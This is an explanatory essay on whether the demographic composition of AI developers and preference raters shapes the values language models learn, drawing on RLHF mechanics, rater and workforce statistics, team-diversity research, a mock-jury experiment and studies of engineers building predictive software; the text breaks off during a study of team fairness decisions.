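# Does demographic diversity among developers and raters change the values AI models learn?

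## How people's judgements enter a language model

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Companies build these models in stages, and at most stages people judge what a good answer looks like. As well as judging spelling and facts, they decide how the model should answer a question about abortion, when it should refuse a request and which jokes count as cruel.

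The people who make these decisions are not a representative sample of humanity, and some observers worry that this affects the models. Sarah Steinberg, who heads global public policy partnerships at LinkedIn, warned of an AI economy "shaped without the perspectives and talent of half the workforce", as Carrier Management (2026) reported. Her worry is about composition, meaning the shares of demographic groups (by gender, age, ethnicity, country, education, religion or politics) among the people involved. Whether composition changes the finished model is hard to settle, because one person's opinion passes through several steps before it affects any of the model's answers.

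### The stages and the people in them

In the first stage, pretraining, developers collect a vast body of text, mostly from the web, and train the model until it predicts the next word well. "Developers" here means anyone at the company who decides on data, rules, training or release. The views that enter at this stage are those of the millions of people who wrote the text and the few developers who chose the sources. The resulting model is fluent but does not reliably answer questions or follow requests.

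Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a language model into something closer to an assistant. People write example answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Each training step makes the example answer slightly more probable given the request. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the public documents behind six families of models, reports that when Meta hired writers for Llama 2 in 2023, it tested candidates on grammar, reading comprehension and sensitive topics.

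In preference optimization, the next stage, raters see two or more answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. Their choices form the preference data, which the developer uses to train the model to favour the kind of answer raters chose. Raters for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, ranked between four and nine answers at a time, while Anthropic's raters that year chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn. Developers now also use AI feedback, in which a model does part of the rating.

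Staff, outside specialists and more raters then test the model by questioning it, scoring its answers and trying to provoke harmful ones. Their judgements usually affect the model indirectly, by influencing what the developers decide to fix.

Before any of this, developers choose the goals. Chalkidis found the same three goals (helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness) in almost every project and concluded that the development team had most likely chosen them, though the documents for half of the model families include no statement about who chose them. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote that their objectives expressed "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

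### How one comparison becomes a training signal

For example, a user might ask whether their country should admit more refugees. Answer A gives arguments on both sides, and answer B argues for admitting more. A rater picks A. The developer stores the request, the chosen answer, the rejected answer and sometimes an identifier for the rater.

In the classic method, many thousands of such records train a reward model, a second model that predicts a single score, r, for any answer. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices:

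P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of winning. The further A's score rises above B's, the closer A's probability comes to 1. Suppose the reward model scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.0. The difference is −0.6, so the formula gives A about a 35% chance. The rater chose A, so the training procedure gives this poor prediction a penalty of 1.04, the negative logarithm of A's probability. To reduce the penalty, the procedure raises r(A) and lowers r(B). Once the scores reach, say, 0.8 and 0.6, A's predicted chance is 55% and the penalty is 0.60.

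The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common newer method, skips the separate reward model and takes the score from the language model's own probabilities (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025, *Value Drifts*). An answer scores well if the model now makes it more probable than the starting model did. The Bradley-Terry formula then applies to these scores as before.

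The formula has no term for the rater, so each answer gets one score however many people judged it. Where raters disagree, the scores are a compromise between them. If 55 out of 100 raters choose A over B, the best-fitting gap between r(A) and r(B) is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The gap is the same whether each rater was slightly unsure or the raters fell into two camps with opposite convictions.

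### What counts as a value

Researchers infer a model's values from what it writes. Bhatia and colleagues define a value as a pattern of stances. They asked a model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and collected five answers to each. Another model, GPT-4o, estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The model's value on a topic is the average of each of these three probabilities across its answers. A model that averages 60% support, 30% neutral and 10% opposition on immigration has a pro-immigration value in this sense. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications by hand, with 92% agreement.

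The more common approach is to ask a model questions from opinion polls and compare its answers with those of real respondents. In a 2023 comparison that Chalkidis summarizes, Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback tended to reflect the views of liberal, high-income, well-educated Americans. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used a related measure, a list of 75 principles drawn from a representative panel of the US public. Toxicity scores are a narrower measure, in which software rates how rude, hateful or threatening a text is, regardless of the position it takes.

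These measures can give different results for the same model. A poll question with fixed options forces a choice, while an open question lets the model answer that there are good arguments on both sides, so a model could look neutral on one test and partisan on the other. Toxicity and stance scores can differ even more easily, since a courteous essay in favour of closing the border takes a strong position but contains nothing rude. How well a model matches survey answers also depends on whose answers are used, so a model that moves closer to the average American may move further from the average Brazilian. A finding that demographic composition "changed the model's values" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure changed.

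### Teams that talk and raters who never meet

Developers work in teams, where they argue, read one another's drafts and change their minds. If one of them knows that a phrase is an insult in Manila, telling the others may change the whole team's decision. Diversity among developers can therefore influence decisions through conversation, but it may not always help, since people who distrust one another may share less.

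Most raters work alone, often in different countries, and never discuss their choices or learn what the others chose. A rater who spots the insult can mark the answer down but cannot explain why to the rest of the pool, and that mark is one among thousands. The makeup of such a pool can affect the result only through the marks individual raters give and how the developer combines them.

Some small projects combine separate rating with discussion. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how language-technology papers describe their human raters, at least two people separately coded each paper in a reference set. They then discussed their disagreements, and a third person settled any that remained. Large-scale commercial rating rarely allows for such discussion, so evidence that mixed teams make better decisions does not carry over to a pool of strangers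 rating separately.

### The arithmetic of composition

The simplest way to combine a pool's ratings is to average them. If one group makes up a share p of the raters and gives an answer an average rating of a, while everyone else gives it an average of b, the pool's mean is p × a + (1 − p) × b. If the group's share rises by s, the mean changes by s × (a − b), which is the change in share times the gap between the two average ratings.

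Suppose two groups' average ratings differ by 0.2 on a five-point scale, and the developer raises one group's share of a 40-person pool from 30% to 50% by replacing eight people. The mean rating moves by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Replacing every rater, so that the group's share goes from 0% to 100%, would move the mean by only 0.2, the full gap between the groups. Chance affects the mean more than the change from 30% to 50% does. If individual ratings typically vary by one point around the average, the mean of 40 ratings has a standard error of about 0.16, four times the 0.04 shift.

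The same calculation works for choices between two answers. If 60% of one group and 50% of the other prefer answer A, moving the first group from 30% to 50% of the pool raises A's support from 53% to 55%. The gap between the two answers' Bradley-Terry scores grows from 0.12 to 0.20. A wins in both cases, and the outcome flips only where opinion is close to evenly divided. If 60% of the first group and 42% of the second prefer A, the same change raises A's support from 47.4% to 51%.

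For composition to change a model, then, three conditions have to hold together:

- The groups differ in how they judge the answers.
- The difference survives the aggregation rule, the method that turns many judgements into one training signal.
- Training carries what is left into the model's behaviour.

The first condition can fail on its own. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements by having ten raters choose the preferable of two actions in each of its everyday scenarios. Overall, raters picked the action that displayed a given trait at consistent rates across the nationalities, ages and genders recorded. Groups may still have disagreed on particular scenarios, because opposite differences can cancel out in an overall rate. But recruiting a different mix of raters would have changed very little for a developer who averaged over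 the whole set.

### Who the people are

The best recent figures on developers are about gender, and most come from LinkedIn profiles. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) covers US hiring, while Carrier Management reports on roughly 15,000 companies in 27 countries. WomenTech Network quotes an estimate from Stanford's AI Index for the existing US workforce.

| Group | Women's share | Reported by |
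|---|---|---|
| AI professionals on LinkedIn, US, 2025 | 34.3% | WomenTech Network |
| New hires into AI roles, US, 2025 | 26% | Axios |
| New "members of technical staff", US, 2025 | 18% | Axios |
| AI roles at AI companies, 27 countries | 27% | Carrier Management |
| Executive positions in the AI industry, 27 countries | 13% | Carrier Management |
| Data annotators, US | about 50% | Axios |

"Member of technical staff" is the usual title for researchers and engineers at AI laboratories, so that row probably comes closest to the people who train the leading models. Women are also scarce in senior roles, making up 20% of heads of AI and 26% of directors of AI (Fortune, 2026). Data annotators, whose work includes rating, are split about evenly between women and men. The gender imbalance is mainly among developers, who talk to one another, and is much smaller among paid raters, who mostly don't.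 Median listed pay is $223,000 for technical staff and $51,000 for annotators. These figures cover whole occupations, and the handful of people who write a model's rules could look different. The figures also omit ethnicity, religion and politics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, although the number of researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89% since 2017.

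Most of what laboratories have published about their own raters is old. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and kept candidates who tended to agree with its researchers in trial tasks. According to demographic details it released in 2022, the raters were about evenly split between men and women, 75% were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. About 53% were Southeast Asian and 17% were American. Anthropic's raters that year all lived in the United States, about 68% were White, and more than 70% had a degree. By these accounts, the early pools were balanced by gender but young and highly educated, and small enough for a few individuals to influence the results.

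After that, developers published little about their raters. Chalkidis, whose survey runs to September 2025, found no details about raters for GPT-4 or any later OpenAI model. In its documents for Claude 4, Anthropic said only in general terms that it works with data-work platforms. Google wrote that it considers gender presentation, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but did not specify whether those include preference data. There were no demographic figures for Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen.

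*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, none of which covers the demographics of data workers. One indicator covers their pay, location and legal protections. Companies averaged 31% on the 12 indicators about how they acquire data. IBM scored 100%, Google 33%, Anthropic 25% and OpenAI 8%, while xAI and Mistral scored 0%.

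Public datasets come with more information about the people behind them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a project in which more than 13,000 volunteers contributed training data in 35 languages. Men made up 89.1% of them, and the median age was 26. Meta used paid contributors for its Community Alignment dataset. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a vendor hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India at $28 to $90 an hour, and their instructions were to judge by their own opinion.

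Academic researchers disclose little more about their raters than companies do. Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined 2,667 rating tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported the recruitment method for 90.4% of the tasks but gave information about rater training for only 18.7%, and they often omitted demographics. They reported even less about tasks meant to evaluate a model. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) reviewed 29 papers with human annotators on benchmarks, the tests that developers use to compare models. Seventeen gave no demographic information, and none of the 29 gave age, gender or ethnicity.

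Researchers have few datasets that let them vary the mix of raters and measure the effect. Sana and colleagues used PRISM, a public dataset that pairs people's ratings of model answers with survey data about those people, and they note that preference data rarely include this much detail.

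## What team research says about diverse groups

Since the 1960s, psychologists and management researchers have compared mixed and uniform teams that ran companies, played sport or designed products. These teams didn't train language models, but AI developers also make decisions together, so the findings may apply to them.

### Two processes that work against each other

By the early 2000s, studies had found that some mixed teams did better than uniform ones and others did worse. In *Work group diversity and group performance*, van Knippenberg, De Dreu and Homan (2004) proposed the categorization-elaboration model to explain why. The model has since become a standard framework in the field.

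In the model, diversity can help through information elaboration, in which members share, discuss and combine what they know. A developer from Manila who recognizes a local insult improves the team's rules only if she mentions it, the others take her seriously and the team works out how to change the wording. A team from a single city would have less to share. Disagreement can also help, because people who disagree have to give their reasons.

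Diversity can do harm through social categorization, in which members sort one another into "us" and "them". This sorting does harm only when it leads to bias, with members trusting their own subgroup more and cooperating less with the rest.

The two processes also interact, because bias between subgroups disrupts elaboration. The developer from Manila may keep quiet because she expects the others to dismiss her point, or she may speak up and be ignored. Either way, the team doesn't use her knowledge. According to the model, any kind of difference can start either process. For example, differences in age and gender can bring different knowledge into a team, and a difference in profession can split it into subgroups.

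Which process has the stronger effect depends on circumstances such as the complexity of the task and whether several differences coincide. A team that writes rules for medical questions has more to discuss than a team that packs boxes. *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects* (Reinert, Buengeler and colleagues, 2025) describes faultlines as hypothetical dividing lines that appear when several attributes align. A team of three American engineers and three Filipino lawyers has a faultline. If each profession included both nationalities, the team would be just as diverse in nationality and profession, but it would have no obvious place to split. Experiments, mostly with student teams, suggest that faultlines need not do harm when some members of different subgroups share another characteristic.

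Members' beliefs about diversity may matter too. In his inaugural address, van Knippenberg (2007) argued that managers should pay particular attention to how group members understand their own diversity. Homan and colleagues tested the idea that year in *Bridging Faultlines by Valuing Diversity*. They persuaded some mixed groups that diversity helps performance and others that similarity does, then gave them a decision to make. In some groups each member received different information, and in others everyone received the same. Groups that believed in diversity discussed the information more thoroughly and made better decisions, but only when members had different information.

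### The average effect on performance

The largest attempt to combine the evidence is *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 2,638 correlations from 615 reports. The researchers searched in 13 languages. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which made it harder to choose an analysis afterwards for the results it gave. They also decided beforehand that a correlation below 0.1, which accounts for less than 1% of the differences in performance between teams, would be too small to matter.

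All their averages fell well below that line. The last column of the table expresses each correlation as the chance that the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams also performs better, assuming diversity and performance both follow bell curves.

| Type of diversity | Average correlation with performance | 95% confidence interval | Chance that the more diverse team does better |
|---|---|---|---|
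| Demographic (such as gender, age, ethnicity) | 0.014 | 0.001 to 0.026 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive (such as education, values, personality) | 0.020 | 0.001 to 0.039 | 50.6% |
| Job-related (such as function, length of service) | 0.042 | 0.025 to 0.058 | 51.3% |

Among demographic traits, gender and nationality had small positive correlations, while the correlations for age and ethnicity were indistinguishable from zero. Ethnicity made up only 9% of the demographic results, compared with 38% for gender and 35% for age.

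Even 0.014 may be slightly too high. Significant negative correlations for demographic diversity appeared in print only about a third as often as the statistical model predicted. When Wallrich and colleagues removed 23 papers with signs of reporting errors, the demographic average was no longer statistically significant. But it rose to 0.025 when they counted only objective measures of performance. People who rate teams by impression may judge diverse teams somewhat more harshly than the results warrant, though the difference between the two averages could be due to chance.

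Correlations between diversity and performance vary widely around the average. For demographic diversity, 80% of true correlations probably lie between −0.18 and 0.21, so diversity goes with noticeably better performance in some settings and noticeably worse performance in others, and it is hard to predict which. For all types of diversity together, the correlation was 0.058 among research and development teams and 0.020 among other teams, and it was similarly higher when the outcome was creativity or innovation. The link was also stronger for job-related and cognitive diversity when tasks were more complex. None of these conditions changed the correlation for demographic diversity.

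When Wallrich and colleagues analyzed all their registered factors together, few still predicted how diversity related to team performance, and none explained as much as 5% of the variation. Cognitive diversity did worse in more collectivist countries, and the effect of task complexity was marginal. Papers that set out to test diversity reported larger correlations than papers that only listed it among their variables. A separate exploratory analysis found that diversity had a weaker link with performance in countries where people accept large differences in power. The researchers took this as a sign that sharing authority makes it easier for different views to be heard. They could not test whether it helps when a team values diversity or when members feel safe to speak, because too few papers reported either.

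These are correlations, and they may not reflect what diversity does to a team. A company that recruits widely may hire both more women and more talented staff, and its teams would then do better even if gender diversity had no effect on how they worked. Wallrich and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the gender result.

Diversity, as these studies measure it, also differs from composition. The most common measure is the Blau index, which is one minus the sum of each group's squared share. A ten-person team scores 1 − (0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.18 with one woman, 0.50 with five, and 0.18 again with nine. A correlation with this index can therefore show whether performance varies with how mixed a team is, but not whether women and men influence a team's decisions differently, which is what matters for a model's values.

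### Do the two processes cancel out?

Under the categorization-elaboration model, one might expect an average effect near zero if the benefits and harms of diversity are about equal. Suppose diversity correlates at 0.2 with both elaboration and categorization, and that these correlate with performance at 0.3 and −0.3. Multiplying along each path gives +0.06 and −0.06, which sum to zero. Both effects would still be real, and a manager who could suppress categorization would keep the benefit of elaboration.

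Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor tested this explanation in *Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance*, using 218 non-experimental studies covering 37,192 teams. The results supported the second half of the explanation fairly well. Categorization had a strong negative correlation with elaboration (−0.58) and a moderate one with performance (about −0.3). Teams that elaborated more performed better, with correlations of 0.34 for ratings of performance and 0.27 for objective measures.

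The data did not support the first half of the model, which links diversity to categorization and elaboration. Gender, age and ethnic diversity correlated with categorization at −0.01, 0.05 and 0.06, and with elaboration at −0.02, 0.02 and −0.08. None of these figures differed reliably from zero. When the researchers estimated all the links together, ethnic diversity had a slight negative effect on elaboration, the opposite of what they had predicted. Diversity therefore did not have large opposing effects that cancelled each other out. Teams that split into camps share less information and perform worse, but a team's demographics barely help predict whether it will split.

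The measurements behind these results are rough. Few of the studies measured categorization directly, so Reineke and colleagues mostly inferred it from low cohesion, commitment or identification with the team. Team members often rated both how well they got on and how well they communicated. People who are happy with their team tend to rate both highly, so −0.58 may overstate the connection. The figure for ethnic diversity and elaboration comes from only seven studies with 389 teams.

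Traylor, Dinh and colleagues (2024), in *It's about the process, not the product*, reached a more pessimistic result. In 406 effects from 38,304 teams, greater demographic diversity went with more social categorization, and they found no support for a link with elaboration. Team members' education and their occupation or industry affected the strength of these relationships, more clearly for categorization than for elaboration. The disagreement with Reineke and colleagues over categorization may be smaller than it looks, because their confidence interval for ethnic diversity, −0.02 to 0.13, leaves room for a modest increase. The model predicts that demographically mixed teams make more use of what their members know, but neither analysis found this benefit.

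Researchers have rarely tested the full model, so it would be premature to discard it on this evidence. Reinert and colleagues reviewed 172 studies published since 2004. More than half described an interplay between social and informational processes in their theory sections, but only 23% measured one. Researchers also disagreed about what causes what. Some treated identification with the team as something diversity weakens, and others as a condition that determines whether diversity helps. The typical study had about 85 teams of six people, too few to detect a small effect reliably. An earlier review, *What Moderates the Effects of Workplace Diversity?*, also found it unclear which conditions make diversity beneficial.

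### A jury experiment

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides who joins which group. Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, recruited 200 people in Michigan, most of them on jury duty, and formed 29 mock juries of six. Fourteen juries were all White, and 15 had four White and two Black members. Each jury watched a 30-minute video summary of a real trial of a Black man accused of sexually assaulting White victims. Jurors voted privately, and then each jury had an hour to reach a unanimous verdict.

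Coders who did not know the hypotheses watched recordings of the discussions, though they could of course see who was on each jury.

| Average per jury | Mixed | All White |
|---|---|---|
| Length of discussion | 50.7 minutes | 38.5 minutes |
| Case facts discussed, out of 46 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Race-related topics raised | 3.8 | 2.1 |

The mixed juries look like a clear case of elaboration. Black jurors introduced the most race-related topics, but most of the other differences came from White jurors, who each raised 5.3 new case facts on average in mixed juries and 4.3 in all-White ones. White jurors also made fewer errors in mixed juries. Someone mentioned racism in five of the all-White juries, and each time another juror objected that it was not relevant. Jurors raised that objection in only two of the nine mixed juries where racism came up.

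White jurors in mixed groups judged differently even before the discussion began. In the private vote, 33.8% of them favoured a guilty verdict, compared with 50.5% of jurors in all-White groups. Among Black jurors it was 23.3%. These figures imply that if White jurors had voted the same way in both settings, about 42% of the votes from the 71 White and 30 Black people in mixed groups would have been guilty. The actual share was 31%. Of the 20-point gap between mixed and all-White groups, about eight points therefore came from adding people with different opinions. The other twelve or so came from White people judging differently in their presence, an effect that simply averaging the groups' opinions would miss.

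Sommers suspected that sitting with Black jurors had reminded White jurors to guard against prejudice, so they examined the evidence more carefully. He did not measure their motives, and a general wish for approval would also fit the results. Another finding points towards his explanation. Before the trial, half of the juries answered questions about race and the justice system, while the rest answered neutral ones. The race questions lowered guilty votes from 47.1% to 34.4%, about two-thirds of the effect of the jury's composition, but they did not change the content of the discussions.

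The experiment provides weaker evidence about verdicts. Eight of the mixed juries acquitted and seven failed to agree. Of the all-White juries, nine acquitted, four failed to agree and one convicted. Joachim Krueger, a psychologist at Brown University, said in The Brown Daily Herald's *Diversity leads to more thorough group decision making, study finds* (2006) that because the final outcomes did not differ, "Sommers makes too much of the differences in deliberation content". Krueger was right that the experiment established no effect on verdicts. Because fewer than half of the jurors leaned towards guilt at the start and only one jury convicted, it could hardly have done so.

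Several of the other differences only just reached statistical significance, as is common with 29 groups. The case also involved a Black defendant, which gave White jurors an unusually good reason to think about race. It is unclear whether they would be more careful with facts in a contract dispute. Earlier work that Sommers describes suggests that the effect also occurs outside trials. In one experiment, White participants discussed child labour or the death penalty in small groups and then wrote essays. Their essays showed more complex reasoning when the group included a Black member, who was secretly working with the researchers.

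### The Hong-Page theorem

A 2004 mathematical proof by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page is often cited in favour of diverse teams. It shows that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group of problem-solvers will outperform a group of the best individuals. Their paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, treats a problem as a finite set of possible solutions, each with a known value. A problem-solver is a rule that starts from one solution and either moves to another at least as good or stays put. Members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve on the result.

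A small example shows how a team of solvers with different abilities can outperform a team of equally strong but identical ones. Suppose there are four solutions, worth 40, 60, 80 and 100. Solver A can jump from 40 or 60 to 100 but gets stuck at 80. Solver B gets stuck at 40 and 60 but can move from 80 to 100. Averaged over all four starting points, A ends with 95 and B with 75, so A is the better individual. Two copies of A still average 95 because both get stuck at 80, while A and B together always reach 100 because each can move on from the points where the other gets stuck.

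The theorem rests on a few assumptions:

- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution short of the best, at least one solver in the pool can improve on it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.
- The pool contains a limited number of types, and the sample drawn from it is very large.

With a large enough sample, the top performers are all copies of the best type, so they get stuck at the same point. A large enough random group almost certainly includes every type, so someone can always make the next step.

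In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson found an error in how Hong and Page had stated the theorem and argued that the corrected version is trivial, since it compares a group that has every method with a group of clones. Hong and Page had also run computer simulations, in which random groups beat the best individuals without any cloning. Thompson replied that the simulations show the usefulness of randomness, which computer scientists have long exploited, and have little to do with diversity.

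The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the original reading in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), arguing that random groups do well because random selection tends to produce groups with different methods. That seems a fair answer on the simulations, but the theorem still depends just as much on its assumptions. The simulations are limited too, because Hong and Page gave neighbouring solutions unrelated values, so skill on one problem was a poor predictor of skill on the next. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues varied how related those values were and found that the advantage of diverse groups depended heavily on it. When the problem had more of a pattern for an expert to learn, groups of high performers could do better than diverse groups.

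Even if one fully accepts the theorem, it is of limited use for the question of demographics, because it defines diversity as differences in the methods people use to solve a problem. Two women from different countries may use the same method because they took the same course, and two brothers may use different ones. Demographic differences can accompany differences in experience, but the theorem gives no reason to think they do so strongly enough to matter.

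A more basic obstacle is that every solver in the theorem agrees on how good each solution is. Developers looking for the cause of a software fault can usually recognize a better answer once somebody finds it, but they may have no shared standard for which answer is better when they decide how a model should discuss abortion.

### From teams to language models

The same obstacle limits how far the rest of this research applies to language models. Most of it measures performance, such as profits, innovations or a supervisor's rating. A mixed team of developers might release a model sooner without changing how it answers questions about immigration, and new staff who prefer different rules could change those answers without improving the team's performance. A correlation of 0.014 between demographic diversity and performance therefore does not rule out an effect on a model's values. The private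 votes in the jury experiment are a closer parallel because they record opinions on a contested question, and the jury's composition affected them considerably.

Small teams of developers meet the conditions for the categorization-elaboration model, because they talk, do complex work and can see who else is in the room. The number of people from an under-represented group may also matter. Sommers put two Black jurors on each mixed jury because earlier research had shown that a lone dissenter is especially likely to stay silent or give in. Axios reported that women made up 18% of new technical staff at US AI employers. If a company with that share formed teams of six at random, 30% of the teams would have no women and another 40% would have exactly one, so most would lack the two women needed to match Sommers's design. The same reasoning applies to panels of raters or members of the public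 who deliberate before they decide, although their organizers can choose the mix.

Raters who work alone have no discussion for either process to affect. The jurors' early votes changed before anyone had spoken, but unlike a rater at home, those jurors were sitting with the others and expected to defend their opinions to them within minutes.

One benefit of diversity doesn't require people to interact. When several people estimate a quantity and their errors differ, the errors partly cancel in the average, as Wallrich and colleagues note in their discussion of forecasts. If the right answer is 10 and two people say 8 and 12, their average is right. This could help a pool of raters judge whether an answer about the boiling point of water is accurate. But there may be no right answer to whether a joke is cruel. If there isn't, a different mix of raters gives a different average that is no more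 correct.

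## Whether developers' and testers' backgrounds show in what they build

A team that performs well can still build a system that treats some people badly. Critics of the AI industry argue that such systems reflect the narrow range of people who build them.

### The argument about the workforce

West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) made a well-known version of this argument in *Discriminating Systems*, a report for the AI Now Institute at New York University. They reported that women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google, and that 2.5% of Google's whole workforce was Black. They also collected cases of software that worked less well for women or Black people. They argued that the lack of diversity in the workforce and the bias in the software are "two versions of the same problem", linked by a feedback loop. For example, a hiring tool that marks women down leaves a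 company with fewer women to notice the tool's bias.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued for a related but broader position, that safety research should study the social systems around an AI model as well as the model itself. Lazar describes this position in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*.

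One of the main examples in *Discriminating Systems* is an experimental hiring tool at Amazon. The company trained it on past hiring, and it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" or named an all-women's college. Engineers made the tool treat those terms neutrally, but they could not rule out that it would discriminate in some other way, and Amazon abandoned it.

The Amazon case shows how a company's hiring history can enter its software, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of the engineers' backgrounds. The tool learned from records of earlier hires, so a team of women training the same program on the same records would probably have had a similar first result. They might have spotted the problem sooner or refused to use the records, but the case doesn't show whether they would have.

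Developers' backgrounds can affect a model only if developers from different groups notice different problems or want the model to behave differently. Those differences then have to influence something the developers control, such as which text to train on or which faults to fix. Their managers and lawyers have to let the decision stand, and its effect has to last through the rest of training. West and colleagues mostly documented the workforce and the finished systems. To learn what happens in between, researchers need to observe people from different groups building the same system.

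### An experiment with 400 engineers

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) studied about 400 machine-learning engineers. Most were attending a bootcamp at a large research university, and 60 were freelancers with more experience. Of the engineers, 71% were men, 52% were East Asian, 28% White, 15% Indian and about 5% Black or Latino.

Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's scores on a maths test from the kind of biographical details found in a job application. The programs made about 8.2 million predictions for 20,000 new people, and the researchers compared these predictions with the people's actual scores. They also fed in pairs of applicants identical except for gender, to see whether the predicted score changed.

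The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. Some received a representative sample of people to train on, while the others received a skewed sample of people who fitted common expectations about who is good at maths. Within each group, the researchers also varied the financial or other incentives for accurate predictions.

| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | None | Baseline |
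| Representative | None | Less bias, and engineers worked longer |
| Skewed | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate, mainly because predictions varied less, with little change in bias |
| Skewed | The reminder and a plain guide to correcting skewed samples | Less bias among engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it and did worse than those with only the reminder |

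Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased programs, or that engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias did. The test measures how readily people associate men with careers. Skewed data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour, because engineers with better data put in more effort and responded more to incentives.

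This is the most direct evidence against the simple version of the workforce argument, that a woman's code is fairer to women because a woman wrote it. But it doesn't rule out a modest difference. About 116 of the engineers were women. If each engineer counts as one observation, a comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations but could easily miss a smaller one. Only about 20 engineers were Black or Latino, so a gap for them would have to be roughly twice as large to be detected as reliably.

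In the experiment, the researchers supplied the data, but developers at a company often choose it themselves. West and colleagues describe a popular collection of more than 15,000 face photographs for training recognition software, in which only 7% of the images showed Black people. The photographs came from news media of the early 2000s, which mostly featured White men. A different team might have noticed this and looked elsewhere. In that case, biased data would be the immediate cause of a fault and the team's composition an earlier cause. An experiment that fixes the data in advance cannot detect that earlier cause.

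The task was also very different from building a language model. Unlike an answer about abortion, every prediction had a correct value, the person's real test score, so a program was biased if it was systematically wrong about a group. The engineers worked alone, so the experiment can't show whether members of mixed teams change one another's minds.

### Why different mistakes help

Cowgill and colleagues did find one benefit of combining men's and women's work. Two men's programs tended to make the same mistakes. A man's and a woman's programs were about equally accurate, but their errors were less alike, so averaging their predictions gave better results than averaging those of two men's programs.

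The reason is a standard result in statistics. Suppose two predictions have errors that each have variance v (the average squared size of the random part of the error), and the correlation between the errors is c. The error of their average then has variance

(v + v + 2cv) / 4 = v(1 + c) / 2

If two programs' errors have a correlation of 1, the programs always make the same mistake and averaging their outputs achieves nothing. Suppose instead, using invented figures, that the correlation is 0.8 for programs written by two men and 0.5 for programs written by a man and a woman. If each program's error has variance v, the variance after averaging is 0.90v for the two men and 0.75v for the mixed pair. The typical error, the square root of the variance, is about 9% lower for the mixed pair.

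Adding more people of the same kind reduces the variance only a little. For n programmers, the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)c) / n, so ten men whose errors correlate at 0.8 have a variance of 0.82v. Even a thousand such men would stay above 0.80v, while the mixed pair has a variance of 0.75v.

Averaging two programs' predictions cannot remove an error that both programs share. Suppose v is 100 and both programs, having learned from the same skewed data, underestimate women's scores by 5 points. Their average also underestimates women's scores by 5 points, whoever wrote the programs. For women's scores, the expected squared error is 25 + 90 = 115 for the two men and 25 + 75 = 100 for the mixed pair. The mixed pair's predictions are more accurate but equally unfair to women. In the experiment, too, diversity reduced random error and better data reduced bias.

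### Teams deciding what is fair

Developers of language models tend to decide together what to build and rarely average two finished products. A few recent studies have examined that decision stage.

Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, randomly paired software engineering students and gave each pair 24 proposed features for a bank's AI system that would assess credit risk and approve loans. Some of the features would have been unfair to certain customers. The pairs had about an hour to discuss them all and give each feature a priority from one to four. In 13 of the 27 pairs, at least one student identified as LGBTQ.

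Pairs with and without an LGBTQ member generally favoured the fair features and rejected the unfair ones. The pairs with an LGBTQ member rejected unfair features more consistently and made fewer mistakes. They explained their choices more in terms of inclusion and discrimination, while the other pairs were more pragmatic and focused on the project's goals.

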